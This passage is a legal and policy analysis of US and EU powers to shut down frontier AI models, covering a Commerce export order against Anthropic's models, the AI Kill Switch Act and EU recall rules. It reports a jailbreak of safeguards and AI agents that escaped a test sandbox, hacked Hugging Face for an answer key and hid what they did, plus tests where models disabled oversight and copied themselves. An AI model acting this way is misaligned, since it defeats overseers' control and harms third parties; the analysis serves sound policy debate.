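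A foreign person is, roughly, an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If using Fable 5 counted as a release, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco could not use it without a licence, even at Anthropic's own offices.

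Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations, the rules under that Act, let BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export control expert said the department had never used its power over emerging technology before.

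According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic could apply for a licence through a BIS website, and the requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter. In form, then, Commerce prohibited access by foreigners without a licence, which Anthropic did not have, rather than ordering anyone to stop running a model. The prohibition took effect immediately.

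### What refusal could have cost

Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, a person who willfully violates the Export Control Reform Act, or an order issued under it, faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. The maximum prison term is twice the FRONTIER Act's, and, as under that act, prosecutors would not have to prove harm.

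The export statute is broader than a refusal offence because it also punishes breaches of general rules. In Anthropic's case, however, it would have worked like a refusal offence. No published rule clearly required a licence to let a foreigner use a hosted model, so the letter created the duty. Serving a user in France, which was ordinary business at 5 pm, might have been a crime at 6 pm.

Besides the company, the statute covers anyone who permits or approves a violation, which would include executives who decided to keep the models running. It also covers anyone who sells or uses an exported item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 through their cloud services, so they would have taken a serious risk by continuing to do so.

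The civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, so the total could have far exceeded the criminal fine. If Commerce had treated each foreign user as a separate violation, 10,000 users would have meant up to $3 billion in penalties. Commerce can also ban a convicted company from exporting anything for up to ten years. If letting a foreigner use a model is an export, as Commerce maintained, the ban would shut down most of Anthropic's business abroad.

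The public could see that the models were no longer available, but only Anthropic could tell whether its own foreign employees had stopped using them. Export law gives the government ways to check. It requires companies to keep certain records, lets officials inspect their books, and makes it illegal to mislead the Commerce Department.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because it would have missed a foreign student in Boston and cut off an American travelling in Spain. To avoid both errors, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship or immigration status of everyone who used the model.

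Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes in passing that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose. A worldwide outage drew more attention to the order than a notice to foreign customers would have. But the maximum penalty was 20 years in prison, so few lawyers would have advised Anthropic to let some foreigners keep using the models while it built an identity check.

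Calling this simple overcompliance is misleading, because Lutnick said that taking the models offline was the goal. Export law gives Commerce no obvious power to stop an American from using an American company's model in the United States. Commerce demanded that Anthropic distinguish users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do, and so obtained a worldwide halt that it probably could not have ordered directly. A provider that had already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, so the same letter would have had a much smaller effect.

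The order also restricted people who could help fix the problem. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls on the weights could bar some of the researchers needed to address the government's concerns. Anthropic's foreign employees regained permission to use Mythos 5 only after two weeks.

### What made Anthropic comply?

Anthropic resisted requests for most of Friday and complied within five hours of receiving the letter. Many of the other pressures on it did not change between noon and 10 pm. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and had filed for a stock market listing, which open hostility with the administration could obstruct. The Pentagon had already labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models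 for surveillance or autonomous weapons. None of this had persuaded Amodei to withdraw Fable 5 that afternoon, so the letter made a difference.

It is much harder to tell from one case how much of that difference came from the criminal penalties. The letter created a legal duty and threatened civil and criminal penalties at the same time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it disagreed with the order but was complying with a "legal directive". It might have done the same if the worst penalty had been a fine. The planned listing would also have made open defiance far more expensive, because few investors want shares in a company that prosecutors are about to charge.

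Anthropic was also unusually easy to compel. It hosted both models itself or through a few large partners, so it could shut them down in an evening. It also supported the general idea of such a power, saying in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. A provider that rejected all regulation might have kept its model running while it challenged the order in court, even under the same threat.

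### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. The order had set no test for Anthropic to pass, and according to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security specialists think no developer can currently build such safeguards.

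The order was first eased on 26 June, when a second letter from Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first because Commerce could control who used it. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its release depended on its safeguards.

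Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to users the next day. Anthropic says the main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks harmful requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards too, it is hard to reconcile with the government's reason for restricting the model, which was that those safeguards were too weak.

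Lutnick's explanation put more weight on Anthropic's promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, says his letter of 30 June listed three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter gave no criteria for reimposing it and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic was thus able to restore its models partly by accepting, under the threat of another shutdown, continuing obligations whose detailed terms are not public.

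### Did the halt make anyone safer?

The order probably had little benefit against the particular jailbreak that Amazon found. Anthropic tested the technique on other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anyone who wanted this help during the 18 days could have got it elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

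The government had a better argument than the Amazon report alone suggests. Only the safeguards stood between the public and a model far better than its rivals at breaking into systems, and one research team had bypassed them within days. Officials could reasonably worry that the next bypass would unlock much more of that ability. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, which would explain why Commerce left them alone. Cai and Haslett also report that officials consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". The public has not seen that evidence, so it is hard to judge how serious the danger was.

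Officials also gave journalists other reasons. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. These aims call for different remedies. A new classifier would address the jailbreak, but Anthropic would have to find and close the account of a suspected Chinese user. The letter did not specify which danger it was meant to remove, so there is no fixed standard for judging whether it worked.

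### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order's legality depends largely on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model in an American data centre. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. A Fable 5 user receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, source code or design. BIS wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

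BIS had also taken this view of cloud software for years. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein notes that the House evidently thought Commerce needed the extra power.

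Commerce could reply that a hosted model leaks its abilities through its answers. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. The Harvard essay answers by comparing hosted models to ordinary software. With a great deal of work, programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer a release.

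The object-code comparison is persuasive as a reading of the rules, but it understates the practical danger of distillation. Distillation works well enough that developers spend money to prevent it, and a copy can be useful without matching the original exactly. Congress therefore has a good reason to regulate large-scale querying. But no one can distil a model from one answer, so the danger only weakly supports treating a single question from a foreign student as an export.

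Rozenshtein, a law professor writing three days after the order, found the government's position more plausible. He thought the weights were the clearest fit for export law, but ordinary users never receive them. A dangerous answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use something already under export control, such as software for cyberattacks. Commerce could bar all foreign access on that basis only by showing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. The Harvard essay, written after the letter was published, objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled item that their answers would help make.

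The military-intelligence rule concerns only a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. An order confined to China, Russia and the other listed countries would have been easier to defend, but it would have achieved little because Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries voluntarily.

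Based on the published rules, the critics have the stronger case. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". That may not have mattered much to Anthropic that night, because if a company ignored the letter on the view that it was unlawful, its executives would have risked prison over a question no court had answered. A later section covers the general doctrine on whether a company could raise that argument at a criminal trial.

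### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

While Anthropic negotiated, one of its customers sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to cancel the order. The customer, Legion LegalTech, is an American company with employees in Canada that had built its legal software on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion also planned to seek an injunction to block enforcement. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and that Fable 5 and its answers could count as "informational materials", which a separate emergency-powers law protects from government restriction.

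Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion then dropped the case. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore did not settle whether the order was lawful. A government can easily repeat this pattern by withdrawing each order before a judge rules. It then never has to defend its reading of the law, and the next provider faces the same uncertainty.

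A full court challenge to the order would probably have taken much longer than the order lasted. Anthropic sued over the supply chain label that the Pentagon gave it in February, and in late August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic could keep selling its models to most customers during those six months. Waiting that long with its best models offline would have been far more damaging, so a deal with Commerce was worth more to the company than a legal victory.

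### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the order, whether other models had the same abilities, what Anthropic had to do to have it lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying emerging technologies.

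Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Commerce normally consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on export licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters follow a different process. That may be a good answer for the military-intelligence rule, which provides for such letters, but it does not obviously answer the lawmakers' question about emerging technologies, which concerned a separate process in a different part of the law.

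Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call" from Amazon. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI was responsible for the Commerce Department's assessment work. According to Cai and Haslett, Jassy raised his concerns on Thursday and Anthropic had the letter by Friday evening, which left little time for that work. A fast assessment can still be right, and an emergency power would be of little use if it required weeks of study. But the government gave Anthropic few reasons and no hearing, before the letter or promptly afterwards. By contrast, the export statute requires notice and the opportunity for a hearing before Commerce can impose even a small civil fine.

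The order may have influenced other developers. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen a rival lose two models overnight. Asked in July what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

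Two of the four lawmakers who questioned Lutnick have since proposed putting such powers into law, Jay Obernolte in the FRONTIER Act and Ted Lieu in the AI Kill Switch Act.

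## The AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a powerful AI model after certain serious incidents. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. A company that disobeyed an order would face civil penalties but no criminal charge.

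### The attack on Hugging Face

The bill followed an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the breach in mid-July, and on 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

OpenAI had set the models a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox, a sealed environment that is supposed to have no internet access. According to Lieu's *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), instead of solving the test, the system got out of the sandbox, took tens of thousands of actions and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the answer key. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that more than a thousand agents took part and tried to hide what they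 were doing, while acknowledging to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

The sponsors also had the June order to Anthropic in mind. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) states that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. It also says the bill addresses the problems behind both incidents, though the bill as drafted might not have applied to either.

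### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- It runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- With its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

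The revenue condition is ambiguous. If "such technology" means the particular model, a new model has no revenue from the previous year, so the bill would not cover its provider at first. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and on this reading the Secretary could not have issued an order about it until January 2027. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) summarises the condition in this narrow way. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes it more loosely, as covering companies that earn $500 million a year from the technology. Congress could remove the ambiguity by counting revenue from all of a company's large models together.

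None of the conditions requires the company to have trained the model. A cloud company that hosts someone else's model could be covered if it earns enough from hosting it, and so could a software company whose main product runs on a rented model. The software company could shut down its own product but not the underlying model, so an order to halt the model everywhere would have to go to the model's provider.

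A company that only publishes weights for download probably falls outside the bill, because a download page is not obviously similar to a hosted service and a company that gives its model away may earn little from it. Lieu said in CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that the bill would not affect open-weight models as written. He called them a "difficult problem" because people can change a model however they like once they have downloaded it. This is slightly too broad, since a large company that sold access to an open-weight model on its own servers could still meet all three conditions.

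The Secretary would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The factors the Secretary would consider include the burden on small businesses, the models' abilities and how companies make their weights available. A later Secretary might therefore try to extend the definitions to cover publishers of open weights.

### Keeping a working off switch

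Every covered company would have to be able to stop its model, for everyone or for particular accounts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days from enactment to write the detailed rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. Companies could therefore be bound by the rules three months before they saw the standards.

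When it writes the rules, the agency must also consider requiring companies to be able to take milder measures, such as slowing the model down, rolling it back, reducing its computing power or disabling one capability. These controls would be useful even if nobody issued an order. A provider that could turn off only a model's hacking abilities would give the government a less drastic option than the worldwide shutdown in June, and the provider would find it harder to argue that it could not obey.

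The power over individual accounts is broader than an emergency requires. A company must be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service". Terms of service prohibit many harmless things, such as sharing a password. An emergency order may include any action the company must be able to take, including these suspensions, though the order must be proportionate to the incident. Limiting the suspensions to users connected with the incident would remove most of the danger of officials using them against a critic.

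### What counts as an incident

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
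- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights.

Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition does not clearly require any risk. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program has arguably pursued an unintended goal. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary find an incident at almost any large provider, and companies would have to report many trivial ones. The proportionality requirement limits what the Secretary could then order, but a seriousness threshold in the definition would be better protection.

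The definition also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face "occurred during an internal evaluation". By that description, the attack that prompted the bill may not have been a covered incident.

The Secretary could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue that the agents were still working on the test when they broke into Hugging Face, since they were looking for the test's answers. The bill also covers companies through the technology they offer to others, so the Secretary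 might have been able to issue an order about GPT-5.6 Sol but not about the stronger, unreleased model.

This gap is serious because models tested by Anthropic and Meta have also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to CNBC. But the exception has a purpose. Researchers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving, and one of the bill's supporters cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other servers. Companies would have a reason to test less if every such result could lead to a shutdown order. The bill could exclude tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment, which would protect ordinary research and still cover what happened to Hugging Face.

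Another problem is that an incident must already have occurred. Suppose a laboratory finds that its released model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, but nobody has yet used it that way. The Secretary could not order anything unless the model had also hidden something, resisted shutdown or pursued an unintended goal. The June order to Anthropic would face the same obstacle, because nobody had reported a disaster. Lieu told CNBC that the government needs to be able to shut down a finished model that "might" carry a catastrophic risk, but the order he drafted depends on what a model has done. The FRONTIER Act is better suited to such cases because it lets the Secretary of Commerce act on an imminent risk.

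The government might hear about an incident late, because the bill gives a company 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice the breach, so if the bill had applied, its report would have been due about a month after the attack.

### An order from start to finish

Suppose a model at a covered company copies its own weights to an outside server, and at noon on Monday 1 March 2027 the Secretary orders the company to stop the model from answering requests. To issue this order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement or a judge's.

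As soon as practicable, the company must also preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data the system records about its own operation. Investigators need both to find out what went wrong, but as long as the weights exist, someone could steal the model or switch it back on. The company must tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable. It must then confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

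This confirmation is the first compliance record, and the bill requires the department to verify it through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. If a company never confirmed, the bill would not require this verification, but the Secretary could still investigate the company, subpoena its documents and make its staff testify under oath. Nonpublic information that the company submits would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might be unable to check whether the company had obeyed.

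If the company thinks the order is wrong, it has until noon on Wednesday 3 March to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The request does not suspend the order, so the model has to stay off. The Secretary has five days to decide, and the request is treated as refused if there is no decision by then. A request made at the last moment would therefore be settled by Monday 8 March. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington until 30 April, 60 days after the order.

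The bill does not say whether the court could grant a stay, so the court would presumably apply its ordinary rules. A later section discusses whether the Constitution allows heavy penalties to build up before a judge has considered an order.

The bill is much less clear about how an order ends. The Secretary does not have to give the company reasons, set an expiry date or say what would make the model safe enough to return. Anthropic had the same problem in June. The Secretary must send Congress a report explaining the finding and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline. The FRONTIER Act requires an order to include criteria for lifting it, and Lieu's bill would be fairer and easier to obey if it did too.

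### How much is $20 million a day?

The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules, such as the requirement to maintain an off switch. The maximum would rise to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which include duties to obey an order, preserve the weights and confirm compliance. The company would first be entitled to notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Secretary would also have to consider how serious the violation was, whether the company had broken the rules before and whether it had tried in good faith to comply.

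Even the maximum fine of $20 million is a modest share of a leading provider's revenue. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion that quarter. That is about $185 million a day over 92 days, so the fine would equal about 11 percent of one day's revenue.

Despite that revenue, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. A full quarter of maximum fines would have added $1.84 billion, more than three times that loss. A company might still pay the fines if obeying the order would cost more.

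Suppose, for example, that the halted model brings in 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue, or $74 million a day, and that half of this remains after paying for the computers that run it. Switching the model off would cost the company $37 million a day, and refusing would cost $20 million. If half the customers moved to the company's older models instead of leaving, the cost of obeying would fall to about $18.5 million, slightly less than the fine. These shares are hypothetical, but they show that whether the maximum fine deters refusal could depend on how easily customers can switch to older models.

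The calculation leaves out much of what refusal would cost. A company that defied the order could lose federal contracts, investors and cautious business customers, and it could face enormous lawsuits if the model then hurt someone. The fine itself may deter less than the calculation implies, because the Secretary might impose less than the maximum and would have to hold a hearing first. The 11 percent figure therefore shows that the fine is too small to guarantee obedience, but not that a provider would refuse.

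A flat maximum fine also falls hardest on the smallest companies covered. A company that earned $500 million from its models in a year would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. The companies with the most powerful models can probably best afford to refuse. Setting the maximum as a percentage of revenue would correct this.

A company could escape the fine altogether if a "technical defect" caused the violation, because the text does not count it as a violation if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The text does not limit this exception to minor defects. If a software bug made an off switch fail and a dangerous model kept running for three weeks, the provider could argue that it had broken no rule. The exception is sensible for a late form or a faulty log, but it should not apply to an emergency order.

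### What would a criminal offence add?

Refusing an order under Lieu's bill could still lead to jail indirectly. The Secretary can refer an actual or imminent violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for appropriate relief. If the court orders the company to shut the model down, anyone who deliberately defies that order risks punishment for contempt. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about compliance would also be a crime under existing law.

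Making refusal a crime would therefore mainly save time. Executives would risk prison as soon as they ignored the Secretary's order, even if no judge had repeated it. This immediate risk matters most when paying the fine is cheaper than obeying. In an emergency, the harm could happen during the days it takes to get a court order.

Adding an offence of refusing an order to the present text would be unwise. A manager could face prison because the Secretary had decided that a model pursued an unintended goal, under a definition that covers trivial faults. The order would not have to give reasons or set a deadline. If the Secretary ignored the company's request for reconsideration, the manager could be prosecuted for disobeying an order that no official had defended in writing.

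A narrower offence could avoid most of these problems. It would cover only willful refusal to take a specific action by a stated deadline, and would apply only after the Secretary had rejected a request for reconsideration and given reasons. The civil fine would apply in the meantime, which would last at most a week if the company had requested reconsideration within 48 hours. A week is too long to wait if a model is already attacking a power grid, so the Attorney General would still need to be able to go to court immediately.

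### The case for and against the bill

Lieu's office argues that no current law requires developers of powerful models to keep a working way to intervene, and cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but it does not show that voters support this particular procedure. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that companies able to monitor and stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. Lieu told CNBC that the bill would not slow down model development, and compared it to crash testing for cars.

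Some supporters want much more. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, welcomed the bill but said that addressing the risk of human extinction will take further work. His point is fair, because a shutdown power is of little use against a system that can prevent its own shutdown. The duty to build and maintain the switch is the strongest part of the bill, because no fine or prison sentence can make a company use controls it does not have.

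The main objection to the bill concerns who would give the order. Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, calls it "the catch" that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The August ruling against the Pentagon over its treatment of Anthropic gives this objection some support. The bill relies on consultation, proportionality and later court review to prevent abuse. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require a judge's approval first. It would also have independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examine laboratories and their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Prior approval protects better against political misuse, but the government would need a court that could decide within hours.

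Other countries have reason to worry too, because an order from Washington could switch off a model that their hospitals and banks depend on. The bill tells the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown measures, but does not repeat this instruction for individual orders. Politico notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already asked US diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch".

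### Other bills and where they stand

Of the American bills on AI shutdowns and safety discussed here, only the FRONTIER Act would make refusing an official's order a crime in its own right. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a longer maximum sentence, but it applies to violating or circumventing the bill's ban and pause. Companies would also face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company. The agency proposed in the bill would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, whereas Lieu's bill would require the company to keep the weights.

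Two Senate bills propose smaller penalties. Brian Schatz and Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set binding standards, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026). Its maximum penalty of $250,000 per violation per day is about 0.14 percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, and it would take 80 violations to match Lieu's maximum. Warner's other bill would make developers register their most advanced models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release. Its minimum fine is $100,000 for each day that a model stays available in breach of the rules, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.

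| Bill | Maximum or minimum penalty | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Up to ten years in prison and $1 million per violation, plus up to $10 million a day in civil penalties | Introduced in the House in July; sponsor's summary of changes published on 19 November, without new bill text |
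| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" | Unveiled on 23 September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | Introduced in the Senate on 24 September; no committee vote scheduled by early October |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced in the Senate |

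Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that sponsors of the proposed ban also want a new Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that British lawmakers proposed their own ban on superintelligent AI in September. Banning the building of a system is different from making it an offence to refuse an order to halt one. Sobel's earlier British amendment comes closer to the second, but its offence concerns data centres that fail to prepare for a shutdown.

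By 19 October, 12 other members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored Lieu's bill, ten Democrats and two Republicans. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the House, and they will control the chamber from January. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

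The dispute over state law could delay both House bills. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu says he would reject a federal law that prevents states from setting stricter rules. Trahan's November summary is closer to Lieu's position because it would keep state laws that offer more protection. That would remove one obstacle to combining Lieu's off switch with the FRONTIER Act's criminal offence.

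## The EU's power to recall AI models and Italy's disobedience offence

The European Union already has a power like the ones these American bills would create. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine but no criminal charge. Italy's data protection law makes it a crime to disobey the country's data protection authority, which since 2023 has issued orders against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

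### From a question to a recall

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if discussion is not enough.

The Commission's first formal power is to request information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask a provider for the technical documents the provider has to keep and for anything else needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a misleading answer.

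If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, which are roughly the risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Evaluators can demand the weights, the source code, access to the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what they were testing.

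Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request a measure to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the text sets no such condition for a recall. Read literally, the text would let the Commission request the harshest measure on less evidence than a milder one. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately.

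The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic made a similar bargain with the US Commerce Department in June, but a Commission decision would give the commitments a clearer legal status than Commerce's letter, which the department could revise at will.

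Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure aiming to get the system back from those who already have it, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions refer to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, whereas Article 93 applies the same words to models. The difference matters little for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the word "aiming" matters more, because the publisher could argue that it had complied if it seriously tried to recall copies it did not control, even if it failed.

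Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run or returning to an earlier version of a model, although the Commission might request either to reduce a risk. A restriction, withdrawal or recall applies to the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking users there and continue to serve everyone else.

### Eleven days' revenue

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps the fine for intentionally or negligently disobeying an Article 93 measure at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

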